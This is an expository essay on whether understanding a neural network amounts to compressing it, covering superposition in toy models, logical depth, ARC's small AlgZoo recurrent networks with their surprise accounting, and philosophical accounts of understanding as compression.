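The vector *x* lists the strengths of the features, *h* is the hidden layer, and *b* lists the biases, which are adjustable constants. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of *W* is the vector that represents one feature in the hidden layer.

Elhage and colleagues trained such networks on five features of varying importance, with two hidden dimensions. When all the features were usually present, the network represented only the two most important ones, each in its own dimension. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it represented four features as two pairs of opposite arrows. At 90%, it represented all five as a pentagon.

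In a pentagon, neighbouring arrows are 72 degrees apart. To read a feature, the network measures how far the hidden layer points along that feature's arrow. If the arrows have length one and only feature 1 is present, at full strength, the readings are 1 for feature 1, cos 72° = 0.31 for each of its neighbours, and cos 144° = −0.81 for the other two. A bias of −0.31 cancels the small positive readings, and ReLU sets the negative ones to zero. The table gives the results for three inputs.

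| Features present | Readings for features 1 to 5 | Output after the bias and ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31 | 0.69, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.31, 1.31, −0.50, −1.62, −0.50 | 1.00, 1.00, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.19, 0.62, 0.19, −0.50, −0.50 | 0, 0.31, 0, 0, 0 |

When feature 1 is present alone, the output shows it, somewhat weakened. When the neighbouring features 1 and 2 are present together, the output shows both. But when features 1 and 3 are present, the output shows neither of them and instead shows feature 2, which is absent, because arrows 1 and 3 add up to an arrow of length 0.62 in the direction of feature 2. The hidden layer is in exactly the same state as if feature 2 were present alone at strength 0.62, so nobody could distinguish the two cases by examining that layer.

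Such confusion is tolerable if it is rare. If each of the five features is absent 90% of the time, independently of the others, two or more are present on only about 8% of inputs. If all five were usually present, the packing would cause constant errors.

Elhage and colleagues explain the packing as a balance between two forces. For a version of the network without ReLU, the loss is roughly

L ≈ Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ(Wⱼ·Wᵢ)²,

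where Iᵢ is the importance of feature *i* and Wᵢ its arrow. The first term falls as the network represents more features. The second rises when arrows overlap, in either direction, and this cost always outweighs the benefit of squeezing in an extra feature. With ReLU, negative overlaps cost nothing as long as only one feature is present, because ReLU sets those readings to zero. The network can then afford more features than it has dimensions.

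The overlap makes the hidden layer harder to read, much as tight coding makes a message harder to read. The first bit of the arithmetic code affected all ten letters. Similarly, when feature 1's arrow lies along the first hidden unit, that unit responds to all five features, positively to three and negatively to two. A researcher who recorded only this unit would struggle to label it. Elhage and colleagues suggest that real networks may be noisily simulating much larger networks in which every feature has its own unit, though they say it is very unclear how far their toy results generalize.

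A sparse autoencoder is meant to reverse the packing by rewriting a layer's activations as a much longer list in which nearly every entry is zero. Training rewards it for rebuilding the activations accurately from that list and penalizes active entries. For the pentagon, the autoencoder would turn two numbers into five. If a layer had 2,000 activations and the dictionary had 16,000 entries, the list would be eight times as long, and the autoencoder would need about 64 million weights. Few entries would be active at once, so the record for any single input could still be short, but researchers would have to add a large dictionary to read the network.

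The autoencoder can't recover information that the packing destroyed. Given the hidden state produced by features 1 and 3, it would output feature 2 at strength 0.62, because one active entry incurs a smaller penalty than two. It relies on the features being sparse, just as the original network does.

This suggests that a smaller network should be harder to read than a larger one of equal ability, because it must fit the same features into fewer dimensions. The toy model partly supports this, since five sparse features have to overlap in two dimensions but not in five.

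But when features far outnumbered dimensions and were equally important, Elhage and colleagues found that doubling the dimensions doubled the number of features the network learned. Halving the dimensions should therefore leave the arrows about as crowded as before, but the network would represent half as many features and be less able. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026), which uses the same toy model, similarly distinguishes partial representation, where the arrows overlap and the network still leaves out some features, from full representation, where it represents them all. A network with too few dimensions may therefore lose abilities as well as become more tangled.

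The idea is hard to test on real networks. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) points out that measuring superposition exactly requires knowing the true features, which is possible in its toy network, with 100 features and 20 hidden units, but not in a real one.

The pruning and distillation experiments don't settle whether the inference holds for real networks either, so it is still only a plausible guess. Frankle and Bau's pruned network kept all its units, so its features had as many dimensions as before. DistilGPT2 was easier to read than its teacher in some ways and harder in others, but it is a generally weaker model, so the two weren't compared at equal ability.

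### Short programs that run for a long time

A description can also be perfectly readable and still leave most of the work undone. Charles Bennett, a researcher at IBM, introduced a measure of this work called logical depth. *Measuring complexity* (2019) gives a version of the definition for an object *x* at significance level *s*:

depthₛ(*x*) = the least running time of any program that prints *x* and is at most *s* bits longer than the shortest such program.

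*Algorithmic statistics* (2016) traces the definition of depth through several drafts, the first of which used only the running time of the shortest program. The allowance of *s* bits is useful because a slightly longer program may be much faster, and an object shouldn't count as deep if a few extra bits are enough to produce it quickly. Producing a deep object quickly requires a description more than *s* bits longer than the shortest.

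*Measuring complexity* gives the structure of a molecule as an example. One program could print the positions of the electrons and nuclei from a stored list. It would be very long and very fast. Another could calculate the positions from the laws of quantum mechanics, which would make it much shorter but take a long time to run.

Deep objects differ from both random and repetitive ones. In *Complexity in the Universe*, Bennett treats a long run of zeros as shallow because a short program prints it quickly. A record of coin tosses is also shallow because its shortest program is about as long as the record and only has to copy it out. The second million digits of pi look random, but a small program can calculate the first two million digits and print only the second million. Nobody knows a program for this that is both small and fast, so the string may be deep, though Bennett notes that this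 is unproven.

The program for pi is a good explanation of where the digits come from, but a poor source of facts about particular digits. A student can read all of it, explain why it works and change it to print the third million digits. To find out whether 7 appears more often than 3 in the second million, the student still has to compute those digits.

### The training script as an explanation

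Lillicrap and Kording describe a training script of under 100 lines that, together with the data and the random seed, determines the trained weights. But an engineer has to run the script to get the weights, just as the program for pi has to be run to get the digits.

The hundred-line script is so short partly because it leaves out the images. Lillicrap and Kording say that most of the information needed to specify a working model comes from the world, and a large image collection can take up more space than the weights. The script is therefore a short description only for someone who already has the data. A Go network that learned only by playing itself would be a clearer case of a short description, because the rules, the script and the seed would be enough to specify it.

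*Training LLMs over Neurally Compressed Text* lists differences in batch size, parallel processing and hardware as sources of small numerical errors when a model runs. Training uses the same kind of arithmetic, so a recipe for recovering a network exactly may also have to specify the hardware and the order of the calculations.

Such a network seems logically deep, but this is hard to prove, as it is for the digits of pi, because a program only slightly longer than the script might find the weights much faster. The delay in unpacking is an extra obstacle, since even instant training would only produce weights that nobody could read.

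Lillicrap and Kording nevertheless argue that people should understand networks mainly through their learning rules. In their view, understanding has so far required compactness, so the argument depends on whether a trained network has a compact description. They report that researchers could not readily compress networks for ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, below about 100,000 free parameters. They stress that even the compressed versions weren't understandable in any meaningful sense. Researchers also could not readily turn a network that recognizes handwritten digits into a form people can read.

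Their explanation is that the world is full of detail. An adult knows that balloons are usually rubber or foil, that children and clowns often hold them, and that a famous song has red ones. None of these facts follows from the others, and people know many such facts about each of thousands of kinds of objects. A network that matched human performance would need to store a similar amount of detail, and no notation would eliminate it.

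Lillicrap and Kording propose dividing a network into compact principles and incompressible data. The principles are the architecture, loss function, learning rule and optimization method, which can all be written as short equations and recipes. They recommend a similar approach to the brain, arguing that neuroscientists should ask how it learns to work because its genetic instructions are far more limited than what it learns. Human DNA holds at most about six billion bits, much of it redundant.

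Lillicrap and Kording also consider a possible middle level of description, like the temperature and pressure that physicists use to describe a gas without tracking every atom. They argue that the atoms of a gas are interchangeable and soon lose any trace of their past, whereas each brain cell may be unique and carry traces of its whole history. They accept that a rough description might still help predict something simple, such as eye movements. They leave open whether people will one day understand an ImageNet network, or whether someone might prove this impossible.

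The argument is strongest for a researcher who wants to build a better network, and much weaker as an account of how an existing network works. Lillicrap and Kording admit that they can't say how a network tells a cat from a dog, and the script doesn't show how either. With different images, the same hundred lines could produce a bird classifier, and with a different seed, a cat classifier that uses different units.

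Adding the data to the script doesn't help much. Suppose most cats in the training images are indoors and most dogs are outdoors. The network might learn to recognize ears, sofas or both. Someone who inspected the images might suspect the sofas, but would have to test the trained network to find out. Likewise, the only way to use the script to predict what will happen if an engineer deletes a particular unit is to train the network, delete the unit and look at the answers.

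Some of their pessimism about finished networks also looks dated. They wrote in 2019 that nobody familiar with the available methods would claim a good understanding of AlexNet, AlphaGo or GPT-2. That is still a fair description of whole networks, but Haskins and Adams have since examined the trained GPT-2 and worked out part of how it continues a number sequence.

Learning rules can still explain a good deal about what happens inside a network. For example, the loss function, the number of dimensions and the sparsity of the features are enough to work out why five features end up sharing two dimensions as a pentagon. The direction the pentagon points depends on the random starting weights, because every rotation gives the same loss. With a real network, someone would also have to study it after training to find out what the five features represented.

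## Networks with a few hundred parameters that nobody has explained

A training script is a short description of a network, but a reader has to run it to get the weights. With a very small network, the list of weights is short enough to serve as the description, and the reader doesn't have to run anything to get it. If a short description were enough for understanding, these networks would be easy to explain.

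In January 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit research group, released *AlgZoo*, a set of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters that each perform a simple algorithmic task. The largest that ARC believes it more or less fully understands has 32 parameters. ARC put substantial effort into one with 432 parameters but failed to understand it fully. At 32 bits each, those 432 parameters take up 1,728 bytes, about as much as a page of text.

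The 432-parameter network only compares random numbers and has no facts to store. The difficulty of understanding it therefore can't come from the amount of detail in the world, which is Lillicrap and Kording's explanation for why large networks are hard to understand.

### The task

The networks that ARC has studied longest read a sequence of numbers and report the position of the second-largest. For the sequence 2, 5, 1, 4, the correct answer is the fourth position. They are recurrent networks, which read one number at a time and update a small memory, the hidden state, after each. For *d* hidden neurons and *n* numbers x₀ to xₙ₋₁, the equations are

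h₀ = 0,

hₜ₊₁ = ReLU(W^hh hₜ + W^hi xₜ),

logits = W^oh hₙ.

The matrix W^hi feeds the new number into the hidden state, W^hh carries the old hidden state forward, and W^oh turns the final hidden state into one score per position. The position with the highest score is the network's answer. For *d* neurons and *n* numbers, the three matrices contain *d* + *d*² + *nd* weights, so a network with two neurons and two numbers has 10, one with four neurons and three numbers has 32, and one with 16 neurons and ten numbers has 432.

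### Ten parameters

The second-largest of two numbers is the smaller one. The 10-parameter network gets this wrong about once in 13,000 tries, and ARC can explain why it is nearly always right and why it sometimes fails.

ARC first rescaled the neurons so that the first receives the new number multiplied by +1 and the second receives it multiplied by −1. This doesn't change the network's answers. In the rescaled W^hh, each neuron has a negative effect on itself, of size at most 1, and a positive effect on the other, of size at least 1. In W^oh, the first neuron favours the first position and the second neuron favours the second.

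Suppose x₀ is positive. After the first step, the first neuron holds x₀ and the second holds zero. After the second step, they hold

ReLU(x₁ − *r*x₀) and ReLU(*s*x₀ − x₁),

where *r* is at most 1 and *s* is at least 1. Let Δ be the score for the second position minus the score for the first. It should be negative when x₁ is larger and positive when x₀ is larger. There are three cases.

| Second number | Active neurons | Δ | Answer |
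|---|---|---|---|
| Above *s*x₀ | First only | Proportional to *r*x₀ − x₁, so negative | First position, always correct |
| Between *r*x₀ and *s*x₀ | Both | a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, with a₀ and a₁ almost equal | Correct unless the numbers nearly tie |
| Below *r*x₀ | Second only | Proportional to *s*x₀ − x₁, so positive | Second position, always correct |

A negative x₀ gives three more cases of the same kind, so the input plane divides into six regions, and Δ is linear in each. The network can make mistakes only in the two regions where both neurons are active. There, a₀ and a₁ agree to within about 1 part in 2¹¹, or 2,048, so the network's dividing line is tilted slightly away from the true one, x₀ = x₁. The test numbers come from a Gaussian distribution, which makes every direction in the plane equally likely. The error rate is therefore the combined angle of the two thin wedges between the lines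 divided by a full circle, which is 1 in 2π × 2¹¹, or about 1 in 13,000.

The analysis also let ARC write a better network by hand. If every weight is +1 or −1, with the signs already described, Δ becomes exactly 2(x₀ − x₁), and the network never makes a mistake.

### Surprise accounting

ARC scores explanations with a measure that it set out in ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, partly as an alternative to judging them by the length of a formal proof. The formula is

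total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation.

The first term counts the checks in the explanation that came out right for no apparent reason. The second measures how unlikely the behaviour would still seem to someone who had the explanation. Both terms are in bits, and a coincidence with a probability of 1 in 2ᵏ adds *k* bits.

ARC illustrates this with a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates that has eight inputs and always outputs TRUE. Someone with no explanation would give each of the 256 possible inputs an even chance of producing TRUE, so the behaviour carries 256 bits of surprise. It takes one bit to specify that the last gate is an OR, and this greatly reduces the surprise, because an OR of two random values is true three-quarters of the time. The full explanation is that the bottom half of the circuit computes the opposite of the top half, so one of the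 two is always true.

| Explanation | Its own surprise | Surprise left over | Total (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| The NOT gates in the two halves also follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| The bottom half is the negation of the top half | 23 | 0 | 23 |

The sum resembles the two-part code of MDL, but surprise accounting scores explanations of why a given circuit behaves as it does. With the 256 outputs as data, the best program under MDL would ignore its input and print TRUE. That program is very short, but it doesn't explain why this particular circuit, with all its gates, always gives the same output.

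ARC counts a network as fully understood when the total surprise is as low as the number of bits of optimization used to select the network. Roughly, if only one in a thousand random settings of the weights would do as well, training supplied about ten bits. A much higher total suggests that the explanation is incomplete and that a better one exists.

For the 10-parameter network, ARC counts 10 bits for checking the signs of the weights, 4 for checking whether each entry of W^hh is larger or smaller than 1, and 4 for comparing a₀ with a₁ in the four regions where only one neuron is active. The two near-equalities take 11 bits each, which brings the total to 40 bits, with almost nothing left over. ARC thinks this plausibly matches the optimization, since training probably had to push a₀ and a₁ together. ARC is fairly comfortable claiming a full understanding of the network.

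The count isn't exact. The four comparisons seem to follow from checks that ARC had already counted. For example, where only the second neuron is active, Δ is proportional to *s*x₀ − x₁, and ARC has already checked that *s* is at least 1. Without the comparisons, the total would be 36. The number of bits for a check also depends on what else might have been true. Counting one bit for the OR gate assumes that the only alternative was an AND gate. A comment on *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* concedes that much of the accounting remains "somewhat ambiguous or informal".

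These uncertainties matter less for deeper networks, where checking every region falls far short of the standard. Each extra number in the sequence gives every neuron another chance to be on or off, so the number of regions can grow exponentially. The weights of the 432-parameter network take up 13,824 bits, and training can't have supplied more bits of optimization than that. At one bit per region, even a perfectly accurate list of cases would be too long if there were more than 13,824 regions.

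### From 32 parameters to 432

The 32-parameter network finds the second-largest of three numbers with 98.5% accuracy. ARC considers a full list of cases inadequate even at this size, so it used approximate symmetries in the weights to treat several cases as one. It thinks it more or less fully understands the network, though it says this is less clear than for the smaller one. It again wrote an improved version by hand, which is right 99.99% of the time.

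The 432-parameter network handles ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. Here, ARC looked for neurons whose jobs it could identify. It numbers the 16 neurons from 0 to 15, and after rescaling it found that neurons 2 and 4 form a small circuit that is almost independent of the rest. With the weights rounded to whole numbers, their updates are

neuron 2 ← ReLU(neuron 2 + neuron 4),

neuron 4 ← ReLU(new number − neuron 2 − neuron 4).

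Together the two neurons track the largest number so far. Neuron 2 holds the previous record, and neuron 4 holds the amount by which the newest number beats it. (If every number so far is negative, the record is zero.)

Three more neurons build on this circuit. Neuron 7 holds the gap between the record and the newest number. Neuron 6 does the same but ignores the number just before the newest, and neuron 1 ignores the one before that. The table shows the values the rounded weights would give for the sequence 2, 5, 1, 4.

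| Number read | Neuron 2 | Neuron 4 | Neuron 7 | Neuron 6 | Neuron 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 5 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| 4 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

After the network has read the 1, neuron 7 holds 4, because the record is 5. Neuron 6 holds 1, because without the 5 the record would be 2. The difference between their values shows that the 5 was the largest number.

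ARC's analysis stopped after these five neurons. Most of the other 11 have many strong connections, so ARC couldn't separate them into small circuits. The rounding also introduces errors, which grow as the neurons become more complicated. ARC had no explanation for how these errors affect the answers.

### A larger network that is easier to understand

The pattern in neurons 6 and 1 suggests a general method, which ARC used to build another network by hand. For each of the ten numbers, this network finds the maximum of the other nine. It has 22 hidden neurons and is 99% accurate, better than the trained network. If it has the same three-matrix structure as the trained network, it has 22 + 22² + 10 × 22 = 726 parameters, about two-thirds more.

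Its main idea is simple, though: leave out each number in turn and find the maximum of the rest. For 2, 5, 1, 4, this gives 5, 4, 5 and 5. Only leaving out the second number changes the result, so 5 is the largest number and 4 is the second-largest. The network still has to convert the value 4 into a position, and ARC's post doesn't explain in words how it does this. The rule is therefore an incomplete description of the 726 weights.

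The number of parameters is a poor guide to description length. The handmade network has more input and hidden weights than the trained one, but even a complete description of it would probably be shorter. In the rounded circuit, every weight into the five decoded neurons is −1, 0 or +1. If the handmade network follows the same pattern throughout, its 506 input and hidden weights need at most 1.6 bits each, or about 800 bits in total, and a program with a loop could probably print them in fewer. The trained network's 272 such weights need 8,704 bits at full precision, or 2,176 if they can be rounded to eight bits without harm.

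The trained network may have an equally short description. A computer can generate its training sequences, so the seed and the training script would be enough to reproduce it. But the script wouldn't show what any neuron does, whereas the handmade network's program would show which neuron computes which maximum.

The handmade network also doesn't explain the trained one. ARC couldn't match most of the trained network's neurons to neurons in the handmade version. The trained network has only 16 neurons, so it presumably can't use the same layout.

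### Is ARC asking for the right thing?

ARC treats an explanation of a trained network as a mechanistic estimate of its performance, deduced from the network's structure instead of inferred from examples. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) illustrates the difference with a network that outputs 1 on each of a hundred test inputs. Sampling would give an estimate of about 1 for the average output. If a mechanistic method had revealed no reason for the pattern, and its best estimate for every other input was zero, only the hundred checked inputs would add to its estimate of the average.

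ARC's more practical test is whether such an estimate can be as accurate as sampling for the same amount of computation. For the 10-parameter network, a handful of operations gave an estimate as accurate as one from tens of thousands of samples. The 432-parameter network is much harder. Running it on 10,000 random sequences would typically give its accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points, and ARC would consider matching sampling by deduction a major breakthrough.

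A person could understand a good deal about the network without passing either test. For example, neuron 2 depends only on itself and neuron 4, so deleting neuron 4 should leave neuron 2 stuck near zero, and the network would lose its record of the largest number. This prediction about an intervention comes from an explanation that ARC counts as incomplete. Similarly, few biologists or mechanics could calculate an overall success rate for the systems they understand.

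An explanation could also pass ARC's tests without helping a person understand the network. ARC expects explanations of large networks to be written in a formal language for an algorithm to read, and says they could be as large and incomprehensible as the networks themselves. It describes its goal as full, algorithmic understanding, while most other researchers want partial, human understanding. ARC also noticed that an explanation could pass by just containing the accuracy figure, so it now requires the same explanation to support estimates for many randomly chosen questions, which makes the explanation more informative but doesn't change the fact that it is written for an algorithm.

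ARC acknowledges the difference, describing its approach as "ambitious" and "mechanistic", "but perhaps not as 'interpretability'". A summary of the talk *Low probability estimation*, however, suggests that matching sampling could provide a formal definition of mechanistic interpretability. That would still require defining "mechanistic", and *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a personal account by one of ARC's researchers, says that ARC has no clear definition of the term.

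ARC's failure to estimate the accuracy therefore doesn't prove that people can't understand the network. The 11 undecoded neurons are better evidence that people don't understand it yet, because any reasonable standard of understanding would require explaining them.

### Later attempts

Two readers attempted the challenge in the comments on *AlgZoo*. One found a formula for what neurons 1, 6, 7 and 8 carry forward, based on the largest and second-largest numbers so far and how long ago the largest appeared. The formula had an R² of 0.992, where 1 is a perfect fit. It also agrees with ARC's account of neuron 6, in which the neuron ignores one number and so should switch from the largest to the second-largest when the largest is the one ignored. But the reader only partly understood how the weights produce this behaviour, and didn't know how the network keeps track of the second-largest number's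 position.

The other, Martin Keane, studied the whole network. He found that almost any deletion badly hurt its accuracy, so an explanation can't ignore the undecoded neurons. He also found that the hidden state moves along a spiral as the network reads more numbers, and that the output weights convert the angle into a position. A smaller shift, about a quarter of the size, helps the network distinguish the second-largest number from the largest. He said his description was lengthy and involved some hand-waving.

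In reply, someone asked whether he could turn the argument into an estimate of the network's accuracy, deducing the correlations from the weights instead of observing them. Keane then worked out which neurons are active at each step. Given the active neurons, the remaining steps are linear and combine into a single matrix. The matrix differs for each pair of positions that the two largest numbers can occupy. With ten positions, there are up to 90 matrices of 256 entries each. Together they contain more than 50 times as many numbers as the network has weights, but they are easier to study because ordinary linear methods apply to them. When the largest number comes first, three directions account for 94–98% of the variation in the scores.

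This explanation seems to cover an easier problem than the original. Keane's formula uses only the two largest numbers, and he found that the network is always right when the other eight are set to zero. Its errors on 4.7% of the original sequences must therefore depend on those eight numbers, so the formula can't predict the 95.3% accuracy without accounting for them.

Neither reader claimed a full explanation, and nobody seems to have published one by October 2026. Lack of effort may be part of the reason. ARC argues that the field has put too little work into fully understanding slightly complex models, and two people working in their spare time made visible progress. Recurrent networks may also be hard to explain. ARC's best results on matching sampling are for networks with random weights and no recurrence. It expects even random recurrent networks to be much harder, because they use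 the same weights at every step, which makes it easier for complicated structure to arise.

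## The claim that understanding is compression

The weights of ARC's 432-parameter network fit on about a page, but nobody can fully explain the network. People who believe that understanding is compression can accept this and reply that the weights are the thing to be understood, and that a description of them would have to be shorter than the weights.

Gregory Chaitin, a mathematician who helped found the theory of Kolmogorov complexity, states the view in its boldest form in *Epistemology as Information Theory* (2006): "Understanding is compression, comprehension is compression!" He treats a scientific theory as a computer program and the facts it explains as the program's output. He takes from Leibniz the point that a theory as complicated as the facts always exists, because a program can just list them. He therefore counts a theory as successful only to the extent that it is shorter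 than the facts.

The slogan says that compression is both necessary and sufficient for understanding. *The Halting Probability Omega* makes the first claim, holding that a law explains nothing unless it is much simpler than its data. *Meta Math! The Quest for Omega* makes the second, holding that a short program with a long output is a theory. *Compression is Comprehension* (Zenil, 2019) also defends the slogan and prefers models that explain more with less.

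If compression is enough for understanding, ARC's network is already a theory of its own behaviour, because its weights and a short program can produce answers for any number of sequences. For a large network, the training script might be an even better theory, since *Irreducible Complexity in Pure Mathematics* counts only a program's size, not its speed. The claim therefore needs some restriction before it can apply to people.

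Philosophers of science came close to Chaitin's idea when they tried to define explanation. Carl Hempel distrusted talk of understanding because a bad explanation can leave people feeling satisfied. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, Michael Friedman replied in 1974 that knowledge also has a psychological side, since people have to believe what they know, yet few conclude that knowledge is merely subjective. Friedman proposed that science increases understanding by reducing the number of independent facts people must accept without explanation. The kinetic theory of gases, for example, derives several separate gas laws from the motion of molecules.

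Philip Kitcher, in work published in 1981 and 1989, counted patterns of argument instead of facts. A pattern is like a form with blanks. To use one, a physicist might fill in the masses and forces, then follow the instructions to derive how the objects move. For Kitcher, the best explanations use the set that yields the most conclusions from the fewest patterns. He also required the patterns to be strict. This rules out "God wanted it, so it happened," which fits every fact only because anything can go in the blank.

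Wilkenfeld's *Understanding as Compression* (2018) explicitly applies description length to people's understanding. On his definition, one person understands something better than another if they have an accurate and more minimal representation of it, and a process that "can generate more information of a kind that is useful" from that representation. The representation is what the person keeps in mind, and the process is how they work out the rest. The context determines what kind of information is useful. For example, knowing which fonts a logic textbook uses doesn't help someone understand logic. Wilkenfeld measures minimality with the two-part code of MDL.

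His example is the economics of supply and demand. Someone who remembers a few principles can predict how a hurricane on the Gulf Coast will affect oil prices, without storing many facts about the economy. If two people remember the same principles, the one who is better at working out the consequences understands more.

### The argument, premise by premise

The case for identifying understanding with compression seems to rest on four premises:

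1. To understand something is to grasp the regularities in it.
2. Every regularity permits a shorter description.
3. Every shorter description exploits a regularity.
4. Whoever holds the shorter description grasps the regularity.

The first two premises imply that if people understand something, they can compress it, that is, describe it more briefly. The last two are supposed to imply the converse, that if people can compress something, they understand it.

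The claim that every regularity permits a shorter description is true only with enough data. Suppose a coin lands heads 51% of the time. Using this bias to encode 10,000 tosses saves about 3 bits, but stating the number of heads takes 14. With a million tosses, the saving is about 290 bits, and stating the number of heads takes 20. Someone could learn of the bias by examining the coin, and after 10,000 tosses they would understand a real regularity that doesn't yet shorten the record.

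Every shorter description exploits a regularity, as long as the language is fixed beforehand so that nobody can add a special command for one network. Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *Why We Care About Understanding*, defend this claim even for ZIP files. A ZIP program finds repeated strings and common symbols, which gives it a rough way to predict what comes next. Queloz and Beckmann cite a study that used an ordinary file compressor to generate new data, although the results were noisy.

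The ZIP file is a counterexample to the remaining claim, that whoever holds the shorter description grasps the regularity. Similarly, the DFloat11 version of Llama-3.1-405B is about a third smaller than the original because a few exponent values are very common. Only the people who wrote the compression software need to know this, so someone can have the smaller file without knowing it.

A person can have a compressed file of a model's weights without grasping the regularity that made the compression possible. The regularity may also be irrelevant to what they want to understand. If they learn about the pattern in the weights' exponents, for example, they will understand something about how a computer stores the weights, but they still won't know how the model works.

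Queloz and Beckmann illustrate the second problem with the astronomer Tycho Brahe's records of the planets. Johannes Kepler compressed two decades of observations into three laws. A stenographer could also have shortened the records by abbreviating frequent words. Kepler's laws predict where Venus will be, while the shorthand predicts only what the notation will look like. Queloz and Beckmann call compression "promiscuous" because people can shorten the same data by using very different structures in it.

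### Is compression necessary?

Wilkenfeld describes a fellow graduate student who memorized a whole proof so that he could write it out quickly in an exam. The proof showed that a system of logic was sound, meaning that its rules never lead from true statements to false ones. If the student had forgotten even a trivial step, he would have been lost. An experienced logician would remember the proof's strategy and the system's rules, and use them to reconstruct the missing step.

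The example shows that memorizing a proof isn't enough to understand it. It is weaker evidence that understanding requires compression, because the logician has less to remember than the student but also knows why each step follows and can repair mistakes. A student who memorized every line and could also justify each one would seem to understand the proof despite having stored all of it.

Wilkenfeld answers that people can store the same information in both long and short forms. He has memorized the multiplication table up to 12, but he can also work out its entries by repeated addition. The student who can justify every line presumably also has a short form, consisting of the rules used in the justifications. On this view, understanding requires a short form from which the person can work out the details, but the person can still remember them.

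A harder case is Wilkenfeld's six-year-old daughter, who knows that he was late home from work because a meeting ran long. That sentence seems to contain nothing to unpack. Wilkenfeld replies that his definition only compares people. His spouse has been stuck in meetings and can work out what might have delayed this one and how he felt about it, so she understands his lateness better, but his daughter can still have some understanding of it.

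This reply defends the definition but is incompatible with part of Chaitin's claim. If the daughter has some understanding but no compressed information, then compression isn't necessary for understanding and only helps explain why one person understands more than another.

But the daughter may have compressed information too. She probably knows that people can't be in two places at once, and so can work out that her father would have been home earlier if the meeting had ended on time. If she couldn't work this out, "his meeting ran long" would just be a phrase she had learned to repeat. Her understanding may depend on a general rule that she learned long before that evening and can use in many other situations.

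Wilkenfeld has a more direct argument for complicated things. Understanding is a state of a person's mind, so if a thing is too complicated to fit in anyone's mind, a person who understands it must have something simpler in mind than the thing itself. People who understand heat as the motion of molecules don't track every molecule. They know a few general principles and can work out further details when they need them. No one could hold 405 billion weights in mind either, so a person who understood a network of that size would have to do so through something much smaller.

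The description a person keeps in mind to understand a network doesn't have to be the shortest one. Keane's matrices for the 432-parameter network contain far more numbers than the network has weights, so they aren't a compression of the weights. But someone could remember the spiral and the few main directions he found without remembering the matrices.

There is a good case that people need some compact representation to understand a complicated network. This is much weaker than the claim that the shortest description of the network's weights is the best explanation of it.

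### Is usable compression enough?

Wilkenfeld agrees that some compression doesn't improve understanding. If a proof happened to contain a run of similar symbols, a rule for remembering the run wouldn't help anyone understand the proof. His definition therefore includes only compression that a person could use to reconstruct the relevant information. He thinks such a rule would rarely be useful to people, although it might be useful to a computer.

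Even a superficial pattern can be useful in some contexts. Knowing that the next patch of paint will probably be blue is a poor way to understand most paintings, but Wilkenfeld considers it important for understanding Picasso's *The Old Guitarist*. An artist who wants to know why a painting provokes a strong reaction might also need to study its colour patterns.

The requirement that a person can use the description rules out the ZIP file. Wilkenfeld says that someone who only knows which button launches a program, and can't do any of the work themselves, doesn't understand much about what it predicts. Unzipping a file amounts to pressing such a button, and so does running a training script. Wilkenfeld does give scientists credit for knowing what sort of result to expect, even if they need a computer for the exact figure.

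The requirement that a description be useful may explain more about understanding than compression does. Suppose a ZIP file of a network and a written account of it are the same length, but only the account helps a person predict what will happen when an engineer deletes a unit. Length can't explain this difference. The account is better because it gives useful information in a form a person can work with. If "useful" means useful for answering questions about the mechanism, the definition assumes much of what it was meant to explain.

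Wilkenfeld considers a similar objection, that useful knowledge would do just as well without compression. He replies that understanding lets people apply the information they have to new cases, so the ratio of new information to old should matter. He argues that it would be odd if being able to derive one new consequence of a mathematical theory counted as much as being able to produce entirely new proofs.

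This is a good reason to count how many new things a person can work out, but it isn't obviously a reason to care how much information they started with. Two people might be able to answer the same questions about an engine, one by reasoning from one page of principles and the other from ten. Wilkenfeld's definition implies that the first understands the engine better, but the only difference may be that the second learned from a longer book.

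Shortness is still useful as evidence of understanding. If someone can answer thousands of unfamiliar questions from one page of principles, they can't have memorized all the answers. If they have a large enough store of facts, it is harder to tell whether they are reasoning or reciting. This is why examiners set problems students haven't seen before.

Another of Wilkenfeld's cases conflicts with the test of understanding used so far, which includes predicting the effects of changes. He imagines someone who has a compact version of a proof but couldn't adapt it to any other system of logic. His definition counts this person as understanding the proof. A short, similarly limited account of a neural network might help someone reproduce the network's answers but not predict what would happen if a part were changed. Such an account would fail to explain the mechanism.

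### Unifying without explaining

Friedman's and Kitcher's accounts face the same problem as Chaitin's, because people can unify facts without explaining them. The simplest way is to join unrelated laws, such as Kepler's laws and a law about gases, with the word "and". This produces a single law but doesn't help anyone understand the originals. Measuring length in bits rules out this trick, since the combined law is at least as long as the originals together.

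Logic is a harder case. Ordinary propositional logic has separate symbols for "and", "or", "not" and "if". Henry Sheffer showed in 1913 that a single symbol, ↑, meaning "not both", can replace them all, and Jean Nicod later reduced the logic to one axiom that fits on a line. Paul Humphreys argued in 1993 that such systems are more unified than the ordinary ones but much worse for understanding.

Queloz and Beckmann reply that the saving is a false economy. Using the single symbol shortens the list of basic symbols but lengthens the reasoning that people do with it. "A or B" becomes

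(A ↑ A) ↑ (B ↑ B),

and "A if and only if B" can be written as

(A ↑ B) ↑ ((A ↑ A) ↑ (B ↑ B)).

It seems right that L(H) falls but L(D|H) rises in the two-part code. The code also offers a remedy, because anyone with a lot of reasoning to write down would save space by defining "or" once as an abbreviation. With enough data, the shortest total description would therefore include some of the familiar symbols again.

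Queloz and Beckmann add that the answer depends on the task. The single-symbol system is a poor tool for everyday argument, but someone studying logic itself learns something important from the discovery that one symbol is enough. A proof about the whole system may also be easier with only one symbol to consider.

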